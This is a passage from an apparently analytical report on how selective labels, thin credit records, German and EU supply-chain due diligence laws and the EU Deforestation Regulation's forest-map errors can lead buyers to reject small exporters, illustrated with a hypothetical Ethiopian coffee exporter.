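Refusals also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show they were mistaken. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described this for bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases him, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for judging a new system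 come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that in lending, tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair an algorithm is for all applicants.

A software company that checks its scores against its clients' current suppliers would have the same problem. It could truthfully report that very few accepted firms caused trouble, but that would not show how many of the refused firms were sound.

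*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only after acceptance. Supplier screening involves both. Dembi Ridge either pays its workers properly or doesn't, whether or not the roaster buys from it, and a visitor could find out which. But whether it would have delivered this container on time has no answer unless someone places the order.

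The group average can go wrong in the same way. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model firms that hire workers one after another and share what they learn. The firms have no prejudice and the groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn from past hires how to interpret each group's test results. If the first few hires from a small group happen to perform badly, firms underestimate the group and stop hiring from it, so no new hires correct the estimate. Firms soon correct an overestimate because they keep hiring from the group. Komiyama and Noda call the result "perpetual underestimation" and find that even a slight imbalance in the groups' sizes often produces it.

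This weakens the defence that averages are accurate. Aigner and Cain assumed that competition would drive out employers with wrong beliefs, but in Komiyama and Noda's model every firm learns from the same incomplete data. If German roasters have bought from 300 exporters in Brazil and five in a small country, one bad shipment from one of the five could distort that country's average for years. The model shows how such an error could last, but it isn't evidence that one has, because it concerns workers and real buyers have other information, including the country indices.

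*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) provides experimental evidence that a first record matters. Pallais hired 952 workers in an online marketplace and gave them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. Being hired substantially improved their later employment, and so did a more detailed evaluation. Since she chose the workers at random, their ability can't explain the improvement. She argues that employers hire too few beginners because the employer pays for the trial, while the worker and everyone who later reads the evaluation benefit. A roaster that pays for the first audit of Dembi Ridge is in the same position, because its competitors can buy the coffee next year.

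Software that looks only for safe choices can make this worse. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) observe in *Hiring as Exploration* that standard hiring algorithms favour groups with proven track records and give no weight to learning about the others.

### What American credit files show

The closest measured case is US consumer credit, where researchers can see both how much credit history a person has and whether that person later defaulted. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers, linked to property records and marketing data, to test how well a widely used credit score predicts default for different groups of mortgage applicants.

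They first had to deal with selective labels, because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on. But more than 90 percent of applicants had some other loan, so they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the two years after applying. In the sample of approved mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

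The measure of accuracy was the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Accuracy was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

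Blattner and Nelson then tested whether better software could close the gap. They built models using data on about 365,000 applicants, including machine learning models with 219 variables, trained separate models for each group, and gave the smaller groups more weight. None of this narrowed the gap much. Differences in what the files contained, such as few accounts, past defaults or only one type of loan, explained about half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default, perhaps because a first default is harder to predict for people whose incomes are less steady.

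To estimate the effect of the noise, they modelled a lender that gives more weight to more precise signals, much like the formula above. To study the riskiest borrowers a bank would still accept, they used the fact that American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending in poorer neighbourhoods. These marginal borrowers defaulted at about the same rate whether they belonged to a minority (6.9 percent) or not (6.3 percent), so the banks did not seem to be holding minority applicants to a stricter standard. The scores were noisier for minority applicants, with errors 2.2 times as large.

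In a simulation that made the scores equally precise, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. Approvals of low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also identified more bad risks. A second simulation removed all the lenders' information except the credit score, and mistaken refusals became more unequal. The other information had been helping disadvantaged applicants, which suggests that when a buyer relies on a score alone, the loss of phone calls and visits may do more harm than the score itself.

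*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of white borrowers fell seriously behind on a payment within four years, so credit scores understated the difference in risk between the groups. But among people who did not fall behind in the next four years, Black borrowers had scores 71 points lower on average, and a gap of about 13 points remained among those with no late payment from 1997 to 2020. The formula predicts this second pattern, because it gives lower scores to reliable members of a group with a lower average.

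Bakker and colleagues cite a proof that a score can avoid both kinds of bias only if the groups repay at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. They also suggest that thin files may result from missed payments early in adulthood, and they cite research in which more account information would have widened the gap between Black and white scores. Fuller records therefore help the creditworthy members of a group without necessarily raising its average. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, adds that the understatement of risk is largest in early adulthood and shrinks as people build up their files in their twenties.

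Some of this should carry over to suppliers, in particular the finding that better models can't replace missing records, but the size of the effects should not. American credit bureaus collect standard facts and match them by social security number, while a supplier's file mixes registry entries, news and forms that may belong to another firm. Default is also easy to count, whereas people hide forced labour, so a supplier score could be badly wrong for years without anyone being able to measure its accuracy. A rejected mortgage applicant's card payments still reach the credit bureau, but records of Dembi Ridge's good deliveries to other customers stay in those customers' own files.

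Other differences suggest that foreign suppliers may fare worse than American borrowers. US credit scores are not allowed to use race, income or location, whereas supplier scores often start from the supplier's country. The lenders in Blattner and Nelson's study were also willing to accept borrowers with a 6 or 7 percent chance of default. A buyer that accepts a risk of no more than 1 percent needs far more evidence to approve a supplier.

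The nearest evidence on foreign sellers comes from online contract work. Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons, in *Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries*, found that contractors from less developed countries were less likely to be hired on a major platform than those from developed countries. The gap could come from thin records, from employers judging individuals by accurate group averages, or from prejudice. Telling these causes apart for coffee exporters would take outcome data that buyers don't yet pool.

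## Due diligence laws and the decision to drop a supplier

If the roaster ever explains why it turned down Dembi Ridge, it will probably mention the law. Large companies in France and Germany must already by law check their suppliers for human rights abuses and some kinds of environmental harm, and the largest companies across the EU will have to do so from 2029. None of these laws requires a buyer to refuse a firm because it has few records, and German and EU law both treat dropping a supplier as a last resort. Even so, the most careful study of German importers suggests that some stopped buying certain products from whole countries as soon as they expected such a law to cover them.

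### The French and German laws

France passed the first of these laws in 2017. It imposes a duty of vigilance on French companies that employ at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a plan that maps the risks of serious harm and explains how the company will assess its subsidiaries and suppliers, reduce the risks, receive warnings and check that its measures work. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company formal notice and, three months later, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for damages. The duty covers only suppliers with which the company has an "established commercial relationship", so it does not require a French roaster to screen Dembi Ridge before a first order.

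The German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act began to apply in 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and in 2024 to those with at least 1,000. A company must analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers, but further down the chain only when it has reason to suspect abuse. Companies that break the law can be fined up to €800,000, or up to 2 percent of turnover if their turnover exceeds €400 million, and excluded from public contracts for up to three years (Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 2024, *Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act*). The act gives victims no new right to damages.

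Two provisions of the act matter most to Dembi Ridge. First, if the analysis shows a risk, the buyer has to take its own human rights expectations into account when it chooses direct suppliers. Second, the buyer has to end a relationship only if the abuse is very serious, a corrective plan has ended without success, no milder measure is available and the buyer has no real prospect of gaining more influence. A buyer does not have to leave just because the supplier's government has not ratified a human rights convention.

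A buyer therefore has far more duties towards a supplier it has hired than towards one it is considering. If the roaster finds underage workers at a current supplier, it has to draw up a plan and follow it through, but it can ignore a firm it has never bought from if it suspects the same there. This gives buyers a reason to be choosier about newcomers than about existing suppliers. This is an inference from the act's structure, not a measured effect, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a first order seldom earns enough to pay for a site visit.

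The act is still in force in late 2026, although the government has largely stopped enforcing it. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual reports that companies must file under the act. The bill would also abolish nine of the thirteen offences, according to *Immediate relief for companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, a notice from WPK, the German chamber of auditors. That same month, without waiting for parliament, the economy ministry told BAFA, the enforcement agency, to pursue only "serious" violations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026), and in November BAFA's online reporting form went offline. The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by August. That month, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that only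 38 people at BAFA were checking supply chains, in a division with 101 posts.

In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed to copy the weakened EU directive into German law unchanged. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, writes that 150 companies would still be covered. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion for an alliance of campaign groups, estimated that about 95 percent of the 4,800 to 5,200 companies now covered would drop out, leaving roughly 250. According to Koch (2026), in *Lieferkettengesetz*, the government was still working on the change in early December, while Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam were asking it to add a right to damages instead.

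If fear of fines was keeping German roasters from buying from small exporters, the roasters should have become somewhat more willing to do so since autumn 2025. Customs records for 2026 would be a good place to check.

### The EU directive after the cuts of 2026

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), adopted in 2024, requires every EU country to pass its own due diligence law. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) rewrote much of the CSDDD before any of those laws had to take effect. *Omnibus I*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests that the number of companies covered may fall by 70 percent.

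| | 2024 version | After Directive 2026/470 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million in turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| First step | Mapping of operations, subsidiaries and partners | Scoping of general areas |
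| Last resort | Ending the relationship | Suspending it |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

Suppose that in 2030 the roaster belongs to a group above both thresholds. Its first task is scoping, which means identifying the general areas of its business where harm is most likely and most severe. It may use only reasonably available information, which, according to the directive's preamble, normally rules out sending questions to business partners. The roaster doesn't have to consider individual firms at this stage, so "coffee from Ethiopia" could be an area.

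The roaster then assesses the worst areas in depth. At this stage it may ask business partners only for necessary information. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the roaster may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. Nearly every coffee exporter in the world falls below this threshold. If several areas look equally risky, the roaster may start with its direct partners.

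When the assessment finds a problem, the roaster must try to prevent or correct it. If that fails, the 2024 text would have required the roaster to end the relationship as a last resort. The roaster must now stop signing new contracts with the partner, suspend the business concerned where the contract's governing law allows, and draw up a stricter action plan if the plan has a reasonable chance of success. Before suspending, it must consider whether doing so would cause clearly more harm than the abuse, and if so it can keep buying. If it does suspend, it must give the partner reasonable notice and keep the decision under review.

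A company that keeps buying from the supplier isn't exposed to penalties for that alone, as long as the stricter plan can reasonably be expected to work. Under the preamble, a company that met its obligations but still missed an abuse should not be penalised either.

This lowers the possible loss in the buyer's formula from the last section. Under the amended directive, a buyer that checked properly should face little or no penalty from the regulator when a problem is found. It could still lose customers, a shipment or a lawsuit under national law, and companies may not trust a regulator to agree that they checked properly. But if a roaster rejects Dembi Ridge in 2030 and blames the CSDDD, the decision would be mostly due to its own caution.

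### Protection for suppliers outside the EU

On paper, an Ethiopian exporter has the same protection as a Portuguese one. The limit on questions covers "business partners with fewer than 5 000 employees" wherever they are. The 2024 directive defines a business partner, broadly, as a firm that has a commercial agreement with the company or does work related to its products, without mentioning location. The notice and the weighing of harm before a suspension also apply wherever the supplier is.

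In practice the protection is weaker than it looks, even for European suppliers. The limit is a duty of the buyer, supervised by an authority in an EU country, and it doesn't give the supplier a right to leave the form blank. If Dembi Ridge's bookkeeper replied that question 47 was unnecessary under Article 8, she might be correct, but the roaster might then buy from someone else.

Separate rules on companies' sustainability reports do let a supplier with up to 1,000 employees refuse to give a reporting company more information than a voluntary standard specifies, and any contract clause that demands more is not binding. The definition of a protected firm doesn't name a country. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, an official summary, presents this as a general limit on what small companies must hand over. However,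 the preamble to the rules applies the cap only to information gathered for the report and leaves due diligence and risk management untouched. The form that Dembi Ridge receives about wages, recruitment fees and accidents is due diligence, so the right to refuse would not cover it.

None of this protects a firm that has no contract yet. Under the 2024 definition, Dembi Ridge becomes a direct business partner when it signs a commercial agreement with the roaster. Until then, the roaster has no duty to give it notice or to weigh the harm of turning it away.

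The rules on risk distinguish between places. When companies look for likely harm, they must consider how well a country's authorities enforce the law and whether the partner is itself subject to the directive or a comparable law. The first factor counts mainly against firms in poorer economies. The second counts against a Bavarian sawmill as much as against Dembi Ridge, because hardly any small firm is subject to such a law.

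### Fewer questions and more reliance on averages

Until companies start to apply the limit on questions, any claim about whether it will help small suppliers is an inference. It will certainly save some of them work. A packaging firm in Portugal, in an area that scoping did not single out, should receive no form at all. Dembi Ridge's bookkeeper would also welcome fewer forms, particularly fewer that repeat the same questions in a different layout. The directive now lists industry initiatives among the sources a company may use, partly so that several buyers can share one set of answers.

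Buyers risk deciding with less information about the firm itself. A scoping exercise that can't involve suppliers has to rely on information that is already available, and for coffee from Ethiopia that is mostly country and sector scores. The amended text also lists "digital solutions" among the resources companies may use, but doesn't require them.

On the hypothetical platform, Dembi Ridge's filled-in score of 63 was just above the alert limit. If the roaster had sent a form and Dembi Ridge had shown that its written policies were as good as its neighbour's, the policy part of the score would have fallen from 21 points to 6. The total would have been 48, too low to trigger an alert. Not sending the form would have saved the bookkeeper an evening's work, but the firm would have lost its order.

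The wording of the rule leaves room for a better result. The buyer may question a smaller partner when it cannot reasonably find the information elsewhere, and for a firm with a thin record it usually can't. The rule therefore gives the least protection from questions to the firms that most need to be asked. This depends on whether a score filled in from a national average counts as information obtained by other means. Going by the preamble, it shouldn't, because the in-depth assessment is supposed to produce accurate and reliable information about the nature and extent of the harm, and a national average can't do that for one warehouse. The European Commission has to publish general guidelines by July 2027 and could settle the point there.

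A buyer that is short of staff might still prefer the average. The law would have made it easier to rely on the score, and the software would have supplied it, but the buyer would have chosen not to telephone.

### What importers did when they expected a law

The strongest evidence on how buyers react comes from *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains*, a study from the Halle Institute for Economic Research (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025). It uses a leak reported by the newspaper Handelsblatt in June 2020. According to a confidential government paper, the planned supply chain act would apply to every company with at least 500 employees in Germany. The report gave companies just above that threshold, but not those just below it, reason to expect a due diligence duty.

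The researchers compared 330 companies with 500 to 600 employees and 299 with 400 to 499, all of which had imported at least one high-risk product in 2019. They used German customs data for 2019 and 2020, grouped into half-years, which show what each company imported and from which country. They matched each product and country to a risk score from RepRisk, which bases its ratings largely on reported incidents, and counted scores of 50 or more out of 100 as high-risk.

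They then tested whether the larger companies' high-risk imports fell relative to the smaller companies' in the second half of 2020, beyond any difference in the two groups' other imports. They also compared companies that bought the same product from the same country in the same half-year. If a lockdown closed garment factories in one country, it would have affected importers in both groups, so the comparison would remove its effect.

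| Outcome, for companies with 500 to 600 employees | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a high-risk product bought from one country | Down 12 or 21 percent | Weakly for the first estimate, strongly for the second |
| Chance of buying that product there at all | Down about 3.4 percentage points | Yes |
| Value of the purchases that continued | Down 11 percent | No |
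| A company's total high-risk imports | Down 9 percent | No |
| A company's total imports | Down 7 percent | No |

Koetter and colleagues report that the value fell by up to 23 percent, reading the larger coefficient directly as a percentage. The exact conversion gives a fall of 21 percent. The two estimates in the first row differ because one also accounts for each company's usual demand for each product.

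The second row matters most to a supplier. Companies seem to have reacted mainly by no longer buying a product from a risky country, while those that kept buying did not clearly buy less. Across the combinations of company, product and country in the data, imports occurred in 51 percent of half-years, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points is modest, about one purchase in fifteen. Results were similar when the researchers dropped the companies nearest the employee threshold and compared those with 550 to 650 employees to those with 350 to 450.

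There was no clear effect on total high-risk imports, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with either a fall of about a fifth or a small rise. At company level, only clients of the four largest accounting firms showed a visible drop. Koetter and colleagues interpret the estimate as a fall of about 19 percent in these clients' high-risk imports, though it is significant only at the weakest conventional level. They suggest that these auditors know more about sustainability rules and may pass that knowledge on.

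A revised version, *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in June 2026. It keeps the main result, a fall of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of sourcing a product from a high-risk country and sector. It adds that the effect was concentrated in more profitable companies and in those that already had several sources for the product. That is plausible, since a company can drop a supplier more easily when it has alternatives. Sellers of ordinary green coffee, which a roaster can buy from dozens of countries, would then be more exposed than sellers of rare products.

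It is unclear how far this applies to small suppliers, because the customs data do not identify the foreign seller or its size. Where there was any import, the average purchase of one product from one country was worth roughly €70,000 in half a year. A small exporter could easily supply that much, but so could a large factory with a minor German customer. There is no sign that importers singled out their smallest purchases for cuts. If they had, the value of high-risk imports should have fallen by a smaller proportion than the number of purchases. The estimates suggest it fell by a larger proportion, though they are too rough to be conclusive.

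Timing is also a problem because the study's only period after the leak is the second half of 2020, in the middle of the pandemic. The comparison removes shocks that hit both groups of companies alike, but not shocks that hit companies with 550 employees harder than companies with 450. A company that postponed an order from December to January would also appear to have dropped the supplier. In February 2021 the government raised the threshold to 1,000 employees, so the act never covered the companies in the study, and they may have gone back to their old suppliers that year.

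The data do not show how the companies chose what to stop buying, either. The researchers used RepRisk's scores to measure risk, but the importers may never have seen them. A purchasing manager could have made the same cuts using news reports and a general idea of which countries have bad factories. The study is good evidence that expecting a due diligence law can push some buyers out of risky countries, but it contains no evidence on whether screening software makes this better or worse.

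### German imports after the act took effect

Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan work at the German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne, which business associations finance. They studied German clothing imports after the act took effect. In the first eleven months of 2023, these imports fell by 14.9 percent in value, and those from Bangladesh, Pakistan and China fell by more than 20 percent. Imports from Morocco, Tunisia, Portugal and North Macedonia rose. Weak demand doesn't seem to explain the overall drop, because German spending on clothes and shoes, adjusted for prices, fell by only 0.6 percent in the first nine months. Import prices rose slightly, so the quantity must have fallen even more than the value.

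The pattern is consistent with buyers leaving countries where they find conditions hard to check, but also with retailers having overstocked in 2022 or wanting factories closer to home after the pandemic. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan acknowledge this alternative and call their analysis indicative. Their analysis has no comparison country. If imports from Bangladesh to Spain or the Netherlands, which had no similar law, fell just as much in 2023, the German act would be an unlikely cause.

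The later figures make the act look less important. *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), from the same institute's news service, iwd, reports that all German goods imports fell by about 10 percent in 2023 and those from the least developed countries by about 22 percent. In 2024 imports from those countries grew again. The article suggests that companies may have doubted whether the act would survive. But the growth came in the same year that the act's threshold fell from 3,000 employees to 1,000, which brought many more German companies under the law.

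A 2023 simulation by Wolfmayr and colleagues, which Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan cite, predicted that the EU directive would cut imports from high-risk countries by 26 percent in the sectors where abuses are most likely. The simulation assumed a much broader directive than the present one. In an earlier analysis of their own, the two IW economists found that trade between France and low-income countries declined significantly after the duty of vigilance came in.

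Their survey is more informative about motives, because it asked companies what they had done in response to the act. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 737 companies in industry and related services answered. Seven percent of them, and 12 percent of those the act affected directly or indirectly, had at least partly withdrawn from countries with weak governance or planned to. Thirteen percent of all companies, and 22 percent of those affected, were buying or producing more in countries with high standards. The answer about withdrawal combines plans with actual withdrawals, and companies that dislike a law may be inclined to report bad effects, though it is unlikely that all of them were exaggerating.

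The act also reached companies far below its threshold. Because of it, 30 percent of companies with fewer than 50 employees had to report to customers, as did 56 percent of those with 50 to 249. Only 3 percent of all companies had appointed extra staff for this, while 8 percent had hired outside service providers, including a quarter of those with 250 employees or more. Some of these providers presumably sell screening software, though the question didn't cover this. If many companies took on a new duty without new staff, they would understandably rely on a grade.

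The IW study's only evidence on small suppliers abroad is a press report. According to the report, 320 factories closed in Bangladesh in 2023, especially small exporters that did subcontracted work and had run out of orders. The report doesn't link the closures to a German law, and demand was weak in several of the country's markets at the time.

### Staying with a supplier

Due diligence laws are meant to make buyers use their influence to improve conditions at their suppliers rather than drop them. Koetter and colleagues could not rule out that some importers in their data used their influence this way, because customs records do not show whether a buyer has paid for improvements such as a fire exit.

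Some research suggests that engaging with suppliers can work. Guoman She found in a 2022 study that there were fewer human rights abuses among suppliers after California made companies disclose their supply chain checks. The law requires only disclosure, so a company can comply without checking anybody. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found that wages rose at suppliers in Costa Rica whose customers had adopted responsible sourcing standards. Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman showed in a randomised experiment with small rug makers in Egypt that firms become more efficient when they gain foreign customers. If that holds more widely, an exporter that is refused an order also loses a chance to become more efficient.

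The German examples are weaker evidence. SPD Berlin's *Antrag 62/I/2026* (2026), a motion to a party conference, quotes a March 2026 review in which the labour ministry reported that German companies and their suppliers in Vietnam had made investments that lowered emissions, and that workers at Kohinoor Mills in Pakistan had gained a working complaints system. The ministry was defending the act and chose the cases itself. Kohinoor Mills is also listed on the stock exchange, and a German customer may do more for it than for a firm with 18 people and a drying yard.

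Another study cited by Koetter and colleagues, by Darendeli and colleagues in 2022, found that companies replace suppliers whose social responsibility ratings have declined. This finding bears on how scores affect suppliers, but agencies mostly rate large companies. A firm with little on record could lose an order because its rating was poor from the start.

A buyer's size probably has a large effect on whether it stays with a supplier. In the Halle data, German companies with fewer than 1,000 employees imported on average about €375,000 a year from high-risk sources, and larger ones about €22 million. A factory owner may repair a ventilation system for a customer that spends millions, but is unlikely to do so for one that spends a few hundred thousand euros. Smaller importers also depend more on high-risk sources, which supply 20 percent of their imports, compared with 15 percent for larger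 companies. Dropping the supplier may be the only response many of them can afford.

This is an argument for the EU's higher threshold, even from the point of view of suppliers in poorer economies. The preamble to the European Union's directive justifies the change partly on the ground that the very largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers. Small importers with no duty of their own have less reason to stop buying from these suppliers. However, the IW survey suggests that the law also affects companies below the threshold. A Hamburg importer with 40 employees that sells Dembi Ridge's coffee to a supermarket chain will still get the chain's questions, and may find it quickest to deal with them by buying the coffee elsewhere.

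## Proving where goods come from

Due diligence laws concern how a buyer chooses and treats its suppliers, but other rules apply to the goods themselves. Under these rules, Dembi Ridge could pass every check on the firm and still lose the sale because of one farmer's plot. The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) applies such a rule to coffee, and the United States applies a stricter one to goods that may contain anything from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Both put the burden of proof on the importer, who passes most of the work to whoever is closest to the field or factory.

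### What the Deforestation Regulation requires

The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. A company may place them on the EU market only if nobody has turned forest into farmland to produce them since 31 December 2020, if the producers followed the laws of their own country, and if the company has filed a statement that includes the location of the land. Mongabay's *EU deforestation law risks leaving Honduran coffee farmers behind* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 4 percent of an importer's annual EU turnover. The company that first places the goods on the EU market, in this case the roaster, is responsible for meeting these conditions, but only Dembi Ridge can find out where its coffee grew.

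The EU has postponed the start of its deforestation regulation twice. Large and medium-sized companies now have to comply from 30 December 2026, and micro and small ones from 30 June 2027. Another delay looks unlikely. *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reported in September that a briefing for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt about the date. The extra six months are only for small companies that place goods on the EU market themselves, so Dembi Ridge, with 18 employees, doesn't get them when its buyer is a large roaster.

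Lawmakers have also cut the paperwork. COSA's *Comunidad de Aprendizaje* (2025), slides from a seminar for the Central American coffee trade, lists the changes the European Parliament and the member states had agreed by December 2025. Only the first company to place goods on the EU market does the due diligence, and very small producers who sell there directly file one simplified declaration. The declaration may help a family forester in Finland, but it is no use to an Ethiopian farmer who sells to an exporter, because he places nothing on the EU market himself.

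In May 2026 the European Commission finished a review of the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) and decided not to reopen it. The Commission expects its simplifications to cut annual compliance costs by about 75 percent compared with the original regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission publishes simplification review of EUDR* (2026). That estimate covers companies with duties under the regulation, but not what exporters and farmers abroad spend. In July the Commission changed the list of products covered, adding soluble coffee only from 30 December 2027 (Baker McKenzie, *European Commission finalizes the EUDR product scope and information system*, 2026). For the year before that date, beans that don't meet the regulation's requirements could still reach European shops as instant coffee made outside the EU.

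### From coordinates to a finding

In September 2025 Belgian and French authorities rehearsed a check on a Belgian coffee company, using real data on four shipments from Brazil, Honduras, Uganda and Vietnam. European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025) describes what they did. Applied to Dembi Ridge, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Dembi Ridge records where each farm is. A plot larger than 4 hectares needs an outline, while a single point is enough for a smaller one. About 90 percent of the world's coffee comes from smallholders with less than 4 hectares.
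2. The roaster's software looks for faulty data, such as a plot in a lake, two farms on the same ground, or an outline with a spike where someone recorded one corner wrongly.
3. The software lays the plots over a map of where forest stood in 2020. If coffee grows today where the map shows forest, it infers that someone cleared the land after the cut-off and flags the plot. Some tools also compare satellite images from different years to find lost trees.
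4. An analyst compares the flagged plot with other maps, including maps of where coffee grows. Whisp, a free tool from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, does this with many public maps at once.
5. If doubt remains, the roaster asks for other proof, such as farm records, a land document, a certification audit, or photographs showing coffee trees too old to date from after 2020. It then files its statement, leaves the plot out or gives up the shipment.

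In the rehearsal, 10 of the 15 Honduran plots were missing from Honduras's own coffee map. The authorities asked the company for evidence from the ground rather than rejecting the plots because of this. They also said the EU's forest map is not definite proof.

The authorities were less willing to accept averages. The company had noted that 41 percent of Uganda's territory is Indigenous land, and they wanted to know whether any of it overlapped with the land where the coffee grew. Legality counts as much as deforestation in these checks, and the authorities also considered national statistics insufficient for that. Unlike a filled-in score, this approach protects Dembi Ridge from being judged by Ethiopia's reputation, but it requires the roaster to have facts about 300 farms, and the authorities said they would normally expect evidence on the day they ask for it. They accepted that many smallholders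 have no papers and that a cooperative's records might be used in place of its members' own.

### Shaded farms on forest maps

The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground, unless the land is mainly in agricultural or urban use. Land where coffee grows under shade trees therefore counts as agricultural, but a satellite detects the trees without showing whether anyone farms the land beneath them.

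The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes the best-known map of the world's forests in 2020. The JRC's *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* compared the map's second version with expert interpretations of 21,752 sample locations and found it 91 percent accurate overall. Of what the map showed as forest, 18 percent was not forest, and the map missed 8 percent of real forest. A farmer who cleared some of that missing forest could pass a check based on the map.

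None of these figures measures how often the map shows an existing farm as forest, which is the error that matters to a coffee grower. Several groups have estimated this rate. Van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond imperfect maps*, compared the EU map's first version with a 2010 land-use map of Indonesia, because land already farmed in 2010 should not appear as forest in 2020. Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, checked two versions of the EU map against reference samples while building a rival map with AI. In *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR at Farm Level*, ICE, an exchange operator that sells a compliance service, tested forest maps on coffee farms that contained no forest. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) reports early results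 from a German team in Mexico.

| Farms | Map | Share shown as forest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, crops grown among other trees | EU, version 1 | 63% | van Noordwijk and colleagues |
| Indonesia, single-crop plantations | EU, version 1 | 35% | van Noordwijk and colleagues |
| South America, all tree crops | EU, version 1 | 43% | Jiang and colleagues |
| South America, all tree crops | EU, version 2 | 10% | Jiang and colleagues |
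| Brazil, coffee | EU, version 2 | 14% | ICE |
| Mexico, 600 coffee plots of 1 to 5 hectares | Several available maps | About 75% | Mongabay |

The Mexican figure may include a few plots that were forest in 2020, since the team described many, but not all, of the plots as decades old. ICE has a commercial reason to find fault with the public map, and the map from its own supplier wrongly failed 3 percent.

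The drop from 43 to 10 percent shows that mapmakers can fix much of this, but they have done so unevenly. Between the two versions, the area where the EU map contradicted Jiang and colleagues' map shrank by 53 percent in Brazil but only 12 percent in Colombia. In Colombia, the EU map now handles large oil palm plantations well but still often classifies small coffee plots among shade trees as forest. *Avoiding Access Inequity Due to classification errors in zero-deforestation value chains* (Gallemore, Berecha and colleagues, 2025) tested five global maps against points collected on the ground in Ethiopia and Tanzania and found high error rates in some areas, particularly for shaded coffee.

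*Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third version, dated November 2025, is more accurate. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a buyer who uses the newest map in 2027. But the EU doesn't require anyone to use its map, and a roaster whose vendor relies on an older one would still get its errors.

Tools that detect tree loss make different mistakes. Farmers prune and replace shade trees, which can look like clearing in satellite images. Jiang and colleagues examined a random sample of places in South America where tree crops overlapped with recorded forest loss. In 36 percent of them, crops had replaced forest, and in 35 percent, farmers had been replanting or managing an existing plantation.

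In Honduras, an adviser from the NGO Solidaridad told Mongabay that a common global dataset had produced 90 percent false positives, and that combining three layers of satellite data had reduced this to 22 percent. It isn't clear whether he meant 90 percent of farms or 90 percent of alerts, but the second fits better with a larger test there by the research groups AidData and COSA. They ran six detection tools on the same coffee plots. Patterson (2026), in *Compliance in every cup?*, reports that the six agreed there was no deforestation at more than 80 percent of sites, but never all flagged the same site. Whether a grower is flagged may therefore depend on which tool the buyer uses.

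The same test shows how a concession to small farms can backfire. Some tools draw a fixed 4-hectare circle around a farm's single point, and in Honduras this noticeably raised the number of deforestation findings. The average coffee plot in Ethiopia is half a hectare (European Forest Institute, 2025), so seven-eighths of such a circle would lie on other people's land. If a neighbour cleared trees there, the tool would flag the wrong farm. Recording the plot's size along with the point largely solves the problem.

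### How errors add up in one container

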